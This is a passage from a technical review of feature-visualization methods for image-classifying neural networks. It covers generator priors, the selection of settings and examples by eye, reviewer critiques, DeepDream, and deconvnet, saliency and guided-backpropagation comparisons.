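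Nguyen and colleagues developed centre-biased regularization to reduce duplicate objects, based on their observation that heavy smoothing tends to produce one blurred object. The method optimizes for 150 steps with heavy smoothing, then for two more rounds of 150 steps with less smoothing. It enlarges the image by 20 per cent before each new round, and it gives the network only windows near the middle of the image. Another 30 steps sharpen the centre, using only the central 127 by 127 pixels of the gradient, and a final 10 steps cover the whole image.

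Centre bias is based on the assumption that a photograph has one object in the middle, which is true of most ImageNet photographs. Centre-biased pictures contained far fewer duplicates. But because the method encourages a single central object, finding one in a picture is not good evidence that the unit responds to single objects.

For their main method, Nguyen and colleagues changed the starting image. The bell pepper class contains red and green peppers, whole and cut, alone and in piles, and they suspected that ordinary activation maximization mixed these types in one picture. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten groups based on their activations in the second fully connected layer. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started the optimization from this blurred average. The ten resulting pictures had more natural colours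 and showed different types of pepper. The method assumes that a good picture lies close to an average of similar photographs.

Some of the content comes from the starting image. With centre bias alone, the picture for the "milk can" unit showed a can without surroundings. When the search started from an average image that contained a blurred brown area, the picture showed a can on a table. The unit may respond to tables, but the picture is not enough to tell. Some pictures for the "grocery store" unit looked like rows of fruit, and the network's top labels for two of them were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second.

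Nguyen and colleagues tested how the starting image affects the result by starting the optimization from blends of two real photographs in different proportions. The optimization usually produced one type of image or the other and rarely a mixture. For the "fishing reel" unit, starting from a fish on grass led to more fish and no reels. In other cases the starting image had little effect. A stuffed pepper turned into a whole one, and optimizing for the "ostrich" unit still produced ostriches when it started from an average of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The starting image therefore influences the result but does not determine it, and its influence varies from unit to unit.

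### A generator network as the prior

All the methods so far change pixels, which makes it hard to coordinate distant parts of an image. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead inverts codes with a second network, trained to turn activations back into photographs. This network learns its prior from the training photographs instead of a hand-written formula, and it reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a network of this type, called a generator, for activation maximization.

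Their generator G takes a code h, a list of 4,096 numbers, and outputs an image. It had learned from ImageNet to reconstruct photographs from the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Its training rewarded it for three things: similarity to the original photograph, similar activations when CaffeNet processed the result, and images that another network could not distinguish from real photographs. To visualize a unit, Nguyen and colleagues kept the generator fixed and searched for the code

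h* = arg max a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖, with λ = 0.005

The gradient passes from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. Keeping each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, based on the codes of validation photographs, improved the pictures substantially.

The generator produces coherent whole images, which the earlier priors mostly failed to do. A single number in the code can affect the entire image, so one optimization step can change an object's size or position. Generators trained on codes from convolutional layers, where each number corresponds to a small region of the image, again produced repeated fragments. The method assumes that the generator can produce whatever the unit responds to.

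Nguyen and colleagues took the resulting images of lamps, birds and candles as evidence that CaffeNet represents the global structure of objects even in its output layer. This interpretation contradicted the earlier suggestion, from work on fooling images, that such networks learn only a few distinguishing features for each class. The argument holds only if the structure comes from CaffeNet and not from the generator.

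The pictures for any one unit varied little and resembled the nine photographs that excited it most. Plug and Play Generative Networks, a later method by Nguyen and others, added a learned prior for the code and some random noise. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues explain it with the joint probability of an image x and a class c:

p(x, c) = p(x) · p(c|x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the image under the prior, and p(c|x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each step of the search follows the gradients of the two parts separately:

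x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

Plug and Play networks apply this rule to the code h instead of the pixels. A denoising autoencoder supplies the gradient of the prior. Because it has learned to restore corrupted codes, its corrections point towards more typical ones. The noise makes the pictures more varied.

Many earlier methods fit the same rule. Setting ε₂ to zero gives activation maximization without a prior, and a Gaussian p(x) gives pixel decay. The first generator method uses both gradients but no noise. Most earlier researchers, however, maximized the raw activation instead of log p(c|x). A picture that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit too, because the animals look alike, whereas maximizing log p(c|x) favours features that distinguish them.

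The formula can also be used to calculate how a prior can mislead. Suppose a classifier gives "school bus" a probability of 0.9 for a patch of yellow and black stripes and 0.6 for a complete bus, while the prior makes the complete bus 100 times as probable as the stripes. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 60, so a method that sampled exactly from p(x, c) would show the complete bus about 67 times as often as the stripes, even though the stripes excite the unit more. If the unit responded equally to both, their relative frequency would depend only on the prior.

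### Does the picture show the unit or the prior?

Nguyen and colleagues tested their generator for this problem. They trained three new networks, each on 2,000 classes, half of them the ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies of those classes. To make the altered copies, they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters for the first network, changed the order of the colour channels from red, green and blue to blue, red and green for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. Then they visualized units for both the ordinary and the altered classes in each network, using the same generator, which had learned only from ordinary photographs.

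The pictures for ordinary classes often had coherent objects, realistic colours and sharp detail. Pictures for the altered classes had cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. If the generator could draw only natural scenes, all the pictures would have looked natural. The comparison within each network is strong because the ordinary and altered units share the earlier layers, the training and the generator. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the pictures closely reflect what the units have learned and that the prior is not the only reason they look natural.

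The experiment did not test units whose response is unaffected by a feature. Each network had to distinguish altered photographs from ordinary ones of the same object, so a unit for cut-up buses probably responded less to an intact bus. Optimizing for that unit therefore counteracted the prior's tendency to produce an intact bus. The hypothetical bus detector that responds only to stripes would not counteract a prior that might add wheels and windows. Testing that case would require a network known to ignore part of an object, and a check of whether the part still appears in the picture. The alterations also affected whole photographs in easily visible ways, so they provide little information about smaller additions, such as the grass under a lawn mower. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that grass in a synthesized picture makes it more likely that the "lawn mower" unit responds to grass, but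 a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers may draw the grass even if the unit does not respond to it.

Another experiment tested why some pictures did not show a typical view of the object. The "school bus" pictures, for example, often had the bus off to one side, which could have been a weakness of the method or a property of the unit. Nguyen and colleagues chose five classes with this problem and moved all the typical, or canonical, photographs of each into a new class. They enlarged the resulting ten classes to about 1,300 images each by adding altered copies, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The units for the new canonical classes produced canonical pictures: an entire bus with wheels and windows, a terrier on its feet, a tabby cat standing. The units for the remaining photographs produced pictures like the earlier ones.

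They also counted how many of the original training photographs were canonical:

| Pictures not canonical | Canonical photographs | Pictures often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

These results are good evidence that the generator does not turn every fragment into a complete object. It drew whole buses for a unit trained on whole buses, but not for one trained on the other bus photographs. The percentages fit this explanation, but cup and joystick fall on opposite sides despite being only one point apart, and the comparison covers only ten hand-picked classes. As in the other experiment, the new network had to separate two kinds of photograph of the same object, which made the complete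 view useful for classification. The result does not show how much of a complete bus an ordinary "school bus" unit needs.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether their method was copying training photographs. For each synthesized picture, they retrieved the most similar photograph of the same class, comparing both pixels and the activations at each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of copying. This rules out the simplest way the prior could have supplied the content, though a generator can add typical features without copying any one image.

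The same generator gave worse pictures for networks whose designs differed more from CaffeNet. It worked well for an AlexNet trained on 205 types of scene, but less well for a heavily modified AlexNet trained on videos. It also did worse on the 22-layer GoogLeNet, and worse still on a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the generator suits networks like the one it learned to invert, or that gradients pass less well through deeper networks.

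Either explanation complicates another of their findings. When they followed a CaffeNet through training, its pictures became clearer as its accuracy rose, and versions trained on 10 or 25 per cent of the photographs produced worse pictures than one trained on all of them. They inferred that picture quality reflects how well a network performs on new photographs. But the ResNet classified more accurately than CaffeNet and produced worse pictures. Clarity may therefore help to compare versions of one network, but it cannot be used to rank networks of different designs.

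The generator can also hide features. Nguyen and colleagues found that it renders human and animal faces poorly, while their earlier method showed faces for some of the same hidden units. Someone who saw only the generator's pictures might not realize that these units respond to faces.

In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful prior is more likely to produce misleading pictures. They cite the altered-photograph experiments as reassurance, but say that it remains unclear whether a given feature comes from the prior, the network or both, and they ask for rigorous ways to evaluate such methods. One of their examples shows how to answer this question for a single feature. They used the generator to find images for which a captioning network would produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. The generator could have been at fault, so they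 erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

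## How settings, examples and winning methods were picked by eye

Researchers using an image prior still had to decide how wide a blur should be, which of the resulting pictures to print, and whether they were better than those of earlier methods. They made most of these decisions by looking at the pictures. Three papers from 2015 and 2016, all with Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune among their authors, describe such choices openly enough for others to examine them.

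### Three hundred settings

Yosinski and colleagues had to set five numbers for their four operations. They first varied each operation alone and found that too much decay made the optimization fail, while clearing too many pixels made the images harder to interpret. Because the operations worked better together, they drew 300 combinations of settings at random, reviewed the resulting images, and kept four combinations.

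| Setting | Decay per step | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Faintest pixels cleared | Least-contributing pixels cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | – | 20% | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

For the "gorilla" unit, setting A showed a few separate regions, B showed fine detail, and C showed broader, smoother shapes. Yosinski and colleagues considered C the best single choice, although they often learned more from looking at all four settings. They used C for most of the other classes they printed and for all their pictures of hidden units. C has the widest blur of the four, almost no decay and no clearing of pixels, so most of the pictures they printed did not use the two clearing rules their paper introduced.

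They gave no score for interpretability and no written rule for the choice, except that the four should produce recognizable images and complement each other. Anyone who looks through many attempts and keeps the best may end up with a good-looking result by chance. Suppose that a setting has no real merit but yields a pleasing image 2 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one of 300 such settings yields a pleasing image is

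1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

or about 99.8 per cent. On average six settings would succeed, and the chance of finding at least four is about 85 per cent. Readers who saw only the four winners would have no way of knowing that they were lucky.

This illustration's main omission is that Yosinski and colleagues reused one setting for many units. A setting that succeeded by luck on one unit would have a 2 per cent chance of succeeding on the next, and about three chances in a billion of succeeding on the next five. Luck in the search is therefore a poor explanation for recognizable pictures across many classes. The illustration also treats the 300 attempts as independent, although similar settings produce similar images, and it assumes that every image is either pleasing or not.

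Reusing a setting does not protect against bias, however. If a wide blur turns many different patterns into rounded shapes that look like parts of objects, it will do so for many units. Someone looking for pleasing images would choose that blur whether the shapes came from the units or from the blurring. Printing some of the 296 rejected combinations for the same units would have shown how much the pictures depended on the choice of settings.

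### Recognizability without activation

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, also searched at random for good settings for their generator method. They varied the weight of the penalty on the code, the number of steps and the step size, and kept the settings with "the highest quality images". They justified this by calling interpretable images the true goal of activation maximization. They repeated the search for each of four generators, so that none would lose just because of unsuitable settings, and then chose among the generators by eye too.

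In the same passage, they mention finding no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture is. The method is designed to maximize activation, so if clearer pictures usually had higher activations, a researcher could choose the clearest one and expect it to be among those that excite the unit most. But suppose one setting gives a clear dog with an activation of 50 and another gives a tangle of fur with an activation of 55. A researcher who keeps the dog is choosing it for how it looks, and the unit's response doesn't support that choice.

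The finding means that recognizability cannot substitute for measuring the response. It is also partly reassuring, because it suggests that choosing clear pictures does not systematically favour those with weak activations. Even a strong correlation between recognizability and activation would not have proved that the clear pictures were faithful, because static-like images can produce high activations too.

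It is hard to know how much to trust the finding, because Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported it in one sentence, without a correlation coefficient or an explanation of how they scored recognizability. They also did not say whether they compared several pictures of one unit or pictures of different units, whose activations may have different ranges. If all the pictures came from the generator, even the worst probably looked somewhat natural, which could hide a relationship that would appear over a wider range of images.

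Other settings were less well documented. For their multifaceted method, which starts the optimization from an average of similar photographs, Nguyen and colleagues tried averaging 1, 15, 50, 100 and 200 photographs. They reported that 15 worked best but did not print the results for the other numbers. They also set the number of groups per class to ten by hand, so if a reader counts ten kinds of bell pepper, that number partly reflects their choice. They described finding the true number of image types for a unit as an open question.

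### Which pictures to print

A network with 1,000 classes and many more hidden units can produce far more pictures than a paper can hold. In their main figure on hidden units, Yosinski and colleagues showed units from eight layers, with pictures from four random starts for each unit. They described these in the caption as "hand picked to showcase the diversity and interpretability of the visualizations". They concluded from the same figure that patterns become more complex and varied in higher layers, with a particularly large increase in variation between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the diversity in the figure comes from choosing units for their diversity.

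Nguyen and colleagues also labelled two of their figures as hand-picked. One showed four pictures for each of several units in every layer, and they used it to argue that units in higher layers respond to a wider range of image types. The other showed pictures that "showcase realistic color distributions and globally consistent objects" for 90 classes, 9 per cent of the network's total. If every picture is good, the method succeeded for at least that share of classes, but the figure would look the same if it had succeeded for 90 per cent.

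Randomly chosen pictures give a better estimate of a method's success rate than hand-picked ones. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues printed 120 randomly chosen pictures for output units "for a better and fair evaluation". If each picture belonged to a different class and a viewer could name the object in 90 of them, the estimated success rate for all 1,000 classes would be 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. They did not publish such a count, but any reader could make one from the printed pictures.

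The random sample also included failures that a showcase would have left out. Several dog classes appeared as blobs of fur texture instead of four-legged dogs. Such failures were one reason the researchers ran their experiment with typical and untypical photographs.

Choosing examples by a fixed rule can also lead to findings. The same researchers displayed pictures for the 15 classes the network recognized most accurately and the 15 it recognized least accurately, and judged the two groups equally good. They attributed the low accuracy to confusion between nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A clear picture of a class therefore does not show that the network recognizes that class reliably.

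When Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues maximized the raw scores for Indian and African elephants, the resulting pictures were almost impossible to tell apart, as were the photographs that most strongly activated the two units. Maximizing the softmax probability instead produced distinctive patterns for each elephant. These patterns might have shown how the network separates the two classes, which the more attractive pictures could not. The researchers did not print them because interpreting them fully would require further work. That is an understandable reason to omit preliminary results, but a paper whose pictures are chosen for being interpretable can lack the ones that bear most directly on the network's decision.

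Publishing the full set of pictures avoids the problem of choosing examples. Yosinski and colleagues' supplement has one picture for every channel of all five convolutional layers, and they put nine pictures for each unit online, including all 1,000 output units. Readers could check the hand-picked figure against the full set. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a later article about the network GoogLeNet, also has an appendix with pictures of all channels. If someone chose the settings by eye, however, that choice still affects every picture in the set.

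### Comparisons between methods

Both 2016 papers ranked their new method against earlier ones by placing pictures side by side. Nguyen and colleagues arranged pictures of the same classes in rows, one row for each method, with real photographs at the top. They said they had not cherry-picked the classes but had used those for which earlier papers provided pictures. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose classes by the same rule later that year.

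The rule probably favours the older methods. If earlier researchers had mostly published their best results, the new method was compared with theirs on classes where the older methods did well. For the multifaceted method, a second rule took the picture for each class from the largest of the ten groups of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the most uniform group would have given even better results, so this rule did not favour their method either.

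Other parts of the comparison were less controlled. Nguyen and colleagues represented Mahendran and Vedaldi's method with their own version, which combined the two priors slightly differently. They judged that total variation alone gave pictures just as good as total variation with jitter. Someone who builds both the new method and its rival may unintentionally put more effort into the new one. Viewers of the figure also know the class names and which rows are new, and either can influence what they see.

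In both captions the researchers called the verdict "a subjective judgement" and told readers to decide for themselves, but said they found the new pictures more recognizable, with more natural colours and more realistic overall structure. These are reasonable criteria for a synthetic photograph, but none of them concerns the network. By these criteria alone, the real photographs in the top row, which required no optimization, would score best.

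Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also optimized images for two units at once. The results included a red bird from "goldfish" and "brambling", and a brambling with horns from "gazelle" and "brambling". Because judging art is subjective, they left readers to judge many of these images for themselves. A viewer's taste can reasonably settle whether an image is good art, but it can't settle whether the image represents a unit correctly, because that depends on the network.

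### The case for subjective evaluation

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues answered this objection in their introduction. They argued that there is no rigorous way to measure human interpretability, and that the same difficulty makes it almost impossible to evaluate image generators with numbers. In their view, researchers should not stop improving qualitative results merely because people have to judge them subjectively.

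The first part of this defence is too pessimistic, at least about recognizability. A researcher can show pictures to people who do not know the classes, ask them to choose each label from a list of ten, and count the correct answers. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The researcher could also compare two methods on the same units, using viewers who did not know which method had produced which picture. Yosinski and colleagues wrote that "in nearly every case" one can guess a unit's class from its pictures. Such an experiment could test that claim, but they did not report a trial with outside viewers. A trial would have quantified recognizability, though it would still have measured how plausible the pictures were rather than how faithful.

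The second part is more convincing. Erhan and colleagues had made useful progress without an objective measure, and if the field had waited for a perfect metric, it might never have developed methods worth measuring. Better-looking pictures are progress for anyone who wants to generate images, but for someone who wants to understand a network, they are progress if they lead to better hypotheses or more accurate predictions, which no one can establish by looking at the pictures.

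Nguyen and colleagues used their multifaceted method to produce a clearer picture for one hidden unit, and it resembled a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most showed turtles and divers but also whales and sharks, and the researchers suggested that the unit might respond to "something underwater". The picture was useful because it led to a hypothesis that they could compare with other evidence.

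The clearer picture had suggested a name for the unit, but it took photographs to show that the name was doubtful. When Nguyen and colleagues grouped the 1,000 photographs that activated the unit most, they also found bells, human faces and trucks. Starting the optimization from an average of faces or cars still produced something like a turtle with goggles. The unit might respond to several unrelated things, or to curved outlines that vaguely resemble goggles and occur in most of the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods for marking the important pixels in a photograph, but neither showed which explanation was right, and they concluded that it was unclear what the unit detects.

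In their conclusion, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues described their pictures as "the most realistic-looking, and thus interpretable" so far. This assumes that looking realistic makes a picture interpretable. Viewers can usually name what is in a realistic picture, but the turtle with goggles shows that they can do so without learning what the unit responds to.

### What five reviewers thought

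NIPS published five anonymous reviews of *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, the generator paper that appeared there in 2016. Three explicitly praised how the pictures looked. The first reviewer called it the best paper they had reviewed in that round and said the images "look fantastic", though they also considered the analysis thorough and honest. The second found the visual quality significantly improved, and the fifth was amazed by it. The fourth was less enthusiastic, partly because the pictures for GoogLeNet and ResNet were not as good.

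The third reviewer asked how far the method merely retrieved training photographs with small variations. The fifth questioned whether the more natural pictures taught people more than those from existing techniques, and asked what advantage the new pictures had over dataset photographs that strongly excite a unit. This reviewer also thought pictures of units in the middle layers looked "equally uninterpretable" with the old and new methods, and saw no evidence of improvement for the units that most needed explaining.

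Nguyen and Dosovitskiy's group pointed out that, besides the difficulty of telling which feature of a photograph matters, a researcher may not have access to suitable photographs and the dataset may not contain the most informative images. These are good reasons to synthesize images instead, but they do not show that a more realistic synthetic image is more informative than a less realistic one.

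After reading the authors' response, the second reviewer asked why more recognizable pictures should count as a substantial improvement in understanding if recognizability is unrelated to activation. The reviewer had already asked whether the older pictures by Simonyan and colleagues might produce higher activations, because their method restricted the images less, and complained of receiving no answer.

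The same reviewer gave the example of a certain auditory neuron in grasshoppers, which would respond most strongly to a sound completely outside the animal's natural environment. The reviewer argued that to understand the neuron, one should examine how its response varies over a range of sounds, not just the sound that excites it most, and how well this variation matches the sounds that occur in nature.

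This objection applies even to a picture that correctly shows the image that activates a unit most. Suppose that two units both have an activation of 10 for a complete school bus. The first also has an activation of 9 for a patch of yellow and black stripes, whereas the second does not respond to stripes at all. Activation maximization could produce the same accurate picture of a bus for both units, even though only the first would respond almost as strongly to a roll of hazard tape.

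The second reviewer did not want the paper rejected over this and left the score unchanged. The reviewer wrote in summary that most of the reviewers considered the paper at least good enough for a poster because of its comprehensive experiments and visually impressive results. None of the five asked for a test in which outside viewers interpreted the pictures. Five reviews of one accepted paper cannot establish how reviewers in the field generally treated such pictures. They do show that at least two of the reviewers knew better pictures did not necessarily mean better understanding.

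### Inceptionism

In June 2015, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, brought synthesized images to a much larger audience. The post started from a scientific problem, that people understood surprisingly little about why some networks work and others do not. Much of the public response was about how strange the images looked. TIME's *See the Fantastically Weird Images Google's Self-Evolving Software Made* described the software as evolving itself, although the technique changes only the image. Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing* compared the technique to planting an idea in a dreaming mind.

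A user shared the post on the discussion site Hacker News the day it appeared, and it received 797 points and 156 comments. One commenter quoted Vincent Vanhoucke, a colleague of the authors, who wrote that the office had turned some of the images into giant posters. He thought there was something deeply interesting "beyond the eye candy", and argued that other kinds of model are just as opaque as neural networks once they are complex enough for a real task.

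Google released the code in July under the name DeepDream. The program repeatedly changes an image's pixels to make it look more like things the network can recognize. *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), an artist's collection of such images, mentions "pig-snails", "camel-birds" and the famous "puppy slugs". By choosing different layers to enhance, the artist found less common motifs, such as bowls shaped like chalices. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) looked back on "psychedelic images" that had grown into a small art movement. It distinguished DeepDream, which brings out whatever is "interesting to the network", from later work on what individual neurons do.

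The popularity of the images is no evidence for or against their faithfulness, but the original post also contained one of the best arguments for looking at pictures. *Inceptionism* explained that people train a network on examples and hope that it learns what matters. A fork, for instance, needs a handle and two to four tines, while its colour and orientation are irrelevant. A picture of what the network associates with a fork can help to check whether it has learned this. The pictures made for dumbbells also showed the muscular arms of weightlifters, and Mordvintsev and his co-authors concluded that the network had not fully captured the essence of a dumbbell.

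The arms in the dumbbell images are more convincing evidence than another neat picture of a dumbbell would have been, because nobody was looking for them. A viewer who expects a dumbbell may accept any picture that contains one, and a researcher may stop adjusting the settings once it appears. A prior that only smooths or shifts an image also contains no information about arms, so it could not have added them the way a generator trained on photographs might. The arms most likely appeared because many training photographs of dumbbells showed someone lifting them.

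The picture does not show how much the flaw matters. An arm may raise the "dumbbell" score slightly, or the network may fail to recognize a dumbbell without one. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells on a rack, and of bare arms without dumbbells, would distinguish between these possibilities. If the researchers had preferred tidier pictures and chosen settings that left one clean object on an empty background, the arms might have disappeared from the picture while the network still relied on them.

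### Authors as judges

After this early period, critics continued to describe these methods as relying on visual judgment. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019), a study of networks that predict which parts of an image attract attention, calls both the deconvnet and the tools of Yosinski and colleagues "essentially qualitative". Isma Hadji and Richard Wildes had already noted in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* that the people judging the visualizations were typically those who had developed the method.

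Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, with various co-authors, chose the settings, selected many of the examples and judged the results for all three of their methods. They ranked each new method above their earlier work, so loyalty to a particular technique does not explain their verdicts. But authors know what a picture is supposed to show and have usually looked at hundreds of similar ones, so they are poor substitutes for a reader seeing it for the first time. Hadji and Wildes proposed comparing visualizations on a common benchmark, using networks trained under the same conditions, as a basis for the metric they called for.

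## Deconvolution, gradients and guided backpropagation

Researchers can compare backward projections more closely than optimized images. The deconvnet, the gradient saliency map and guided backpropagation can all start from the same photograph, network and unit, and they differ in only one operation. Guided backpropagation gives the sharpest pictures of the three and the saliency map the noisiest. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tested what these pictures depend on, and most of their results suggest that the sharper pictures contain less information about the chosen unit.

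### How the deconvnet works

Zeiler and Fergus adapted the deconvnet from an earlier model for unsupervised learning. Their version reuses the weights of the trained network and does no learning of its own. It unpools, rectifies and filters the signal at each layer, working back toward the input.

Unpooling reverses pooling as far as possible. Suppose a pooling neighbourhood holds the values 1, 7, 3 and 2, with the 7 in the top right corner. The forward pass keeps only the 7, and the deconvnet records its position in what Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. On the way back, the deconvnet puts the signal in the top right corner and zeros in the other three positions. The signal therefore returns to the part of the photograph it came from.

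Rectification replaces negative values with zero, as the network does after each filter in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because the network's activations are never negative, a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

The last operation uses transposed filters, which send the signal down through the same weights that carried values up. For example, a unit that computes 4x₁ − 3x₂ from two pixels would turn a signal of 5 into (20, −15). For a filter that slides over an image, transposing means flipping its grid of weights vertically and horizontally and sliding the flipped grid over the signal.

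Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet to project the nine strongest activations of a channel and printed the matching pieces of the photographs beside the projections. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine pieces seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed grass in the background. The deconvnet thus seemed to reveal which part of a photograph excites a unit, which the photograph alone does not.

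### The gradient saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a class score S_c at a particular photograph I₀. Each pixel has three colour values and therefore three gradients, and the map shows the largest of them, ignoring its sign:

M = max over colours |∂S_c/∂I| at I = I₀

A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets the value 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues made each published map by averaging the results for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph. They also used the maps to locate objects.

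A saliency map has a definite meaning, but only for small changes to the photograph. The maps usually show speckle around an object, without clear outlines.

Simonyan and colleagues also compared their gradient method with the deconvnet, one operation at a time. Both methods use the same flipped filters and send the signal back through pooling layers to the same recorded positions. They differ only at the rectifier.

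### Three rules for a rectifier

A rectifier receives a value x in the forward pass and a signal R in the backward pass. The gradient passes R on if x is positive. The deconvnet passes R on if R itself is positive, regardless of x. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive. All three methods replace a blocked signal with zero.

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
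| Forward value x | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal R | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first unit was active, and raising its value would lower the activation the researcher wants to explain. The gradient keeps this negative influence, while the other two methods discard it. The second unit was inactive, and a small change to its value of −1 would have no effect because the rectifier would still output zero. Only the deconvnet passes a signal back through this unit.

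Discarding negative signals can make an unimportant pixel look important. Suppose a pixel feeds the first unit with a weight of 5 and the third with a weight of 1, and has no connection to the second. Its gradient is

5 × (−1) + 1 × 5 = 0

so brightening the pixel slightly would not change the chosen activation. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and gives the pixel a value of 5. That value reflects the support the pixel gives through the third unit but not the equal and opposite effect through the first.

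### The argument from sharper images

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper that mainly showed that networks without pooling layers could classify images about as well as ordinary ones. They wanted to see what such a network had learned, but the deconvnet relies on switches from pooling layers. Without switches, it gave usable pictures for the lowest layers but no sharp, recognizable structure for higher ones.

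Springenberg and colleagues attributed this failure to the higher layers' greater tolerance of variation. If many different images excite a unit, no single pattern can represent it, so the method has to start from a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation uses the record of which units the photograph activated. It also blocks signals from units that would lower the chosen activation, which the researchers described as additional guidance from the higher layers.

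Springenberg et al. tried to compare guided backpropagation fairly with the deconvnet. They first added pooling to their trained network so that the deconvnet would have switches, and found a "striking difference in image quality" in favour of guided backpropagation. Because the network had been trained without pooling, adding it might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. They therefore repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, which had been trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

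These controls support the claim that guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures, but not that the pictures describe units more accurately. Springenberg and colleagues judged the two parts of their paper by different standards. To show that pooling was unnecessary, they measured classification errors and included larger networks with pooling, in case the extra weights explained the improvement. They had no comparable measure for the pictures, though they stated that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

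### Choosing a different unit

A picture that describes one unit should change when the researcher chooses a different unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) by treating all three methods as one family. Each method sends a signal down through the network and uses information recorded during the forward pass. All three use the pooling switches, and all except the deconvnet also use a record of which rectifiers were active. Their combined method, DeSaliNet, is very similar to guided backpropagation.

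They first tried eight combinations of backward rules on a photograph of a trilobite. Object edges appeared only when the method removed negative signals during the backward pass. The pooling switches made less difference. Even when the signal always returned to the centre of each pooling neighbourhood, the combined rectifier rule still gave a clear picture, arguably crisper than the deconvnet's.

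In their main test, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the photograph and the recorded information fixed and changed the signal at the top. They started from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, or from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially those from deeper layers. They concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the information recorded from the photograph and describe individual units poorly. The pictures tended to highlight the main object in a photograph, but choosing the unit for a different class did not change which object they highlighted.

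Zeiler and Fergus started from photographs that strongly excited the unit of interest, so the photographs were evidence about the unit even before any projection. The deconvnet was supposed to show which part of each photograph mattered. For the channel that seemed to respond to grass, a useful control would be to project other channels from the same nine photographs. If those projections also showed mainly grass, the original ones would be poor evidence that this channel in particular responds to it.

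Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the saliency map, too, changed little with the choice of unit. But Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) reported in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that saliency maps changed greatly when they chose a different class. The disagreement may partly reflect how the researchers compared the maps. Two maps with speckle over the same object can look alike even though their values differ at almost every pixel.

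### Recovering the photograph from random filters

Nie and colleagues set out to explain why the methods with the clearest pictures responded least to the choice of class. They began with a network that had learned nothing: one layer of random filters, a rectifier, and random weights connecting the results to the class scores. For a small patch y of the photograph, the backward picture is proportional to

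Σ h(vᵢ) · w̃ᵢ

where the sum runs over the filters and vᵢ is the weight that connects filter i to the chosen class. The gradient uses this weight as it is, so h(v) = v. The other two methods replace negative weights with zero. The term w̃ᵢ is the filter itself, except that the gradient and guided backpropagation set it to zero if the filter was inactive on this patch.

Because the filters and the class weights are random and independent, the average of each product is the product of two averages:

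| Method | Average of h(v) | Average of w̃ | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero | Resembles the patch | Noise |
| Deconvnet without pooling | Positive | Zero | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Resembles the patch | The patch |

A two-pixel example shows why the sum of the active filters resembles the patch. If the patch is (1, 0) and eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions, only three respond positively: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Their sum, (2.4, 0), has the same pattern as the patch. All eight filters add up to zero, which is why the deconvnet gives only noise in this case. A different class selects a different random set of positive weights, but with enough filters the average hardly changes.

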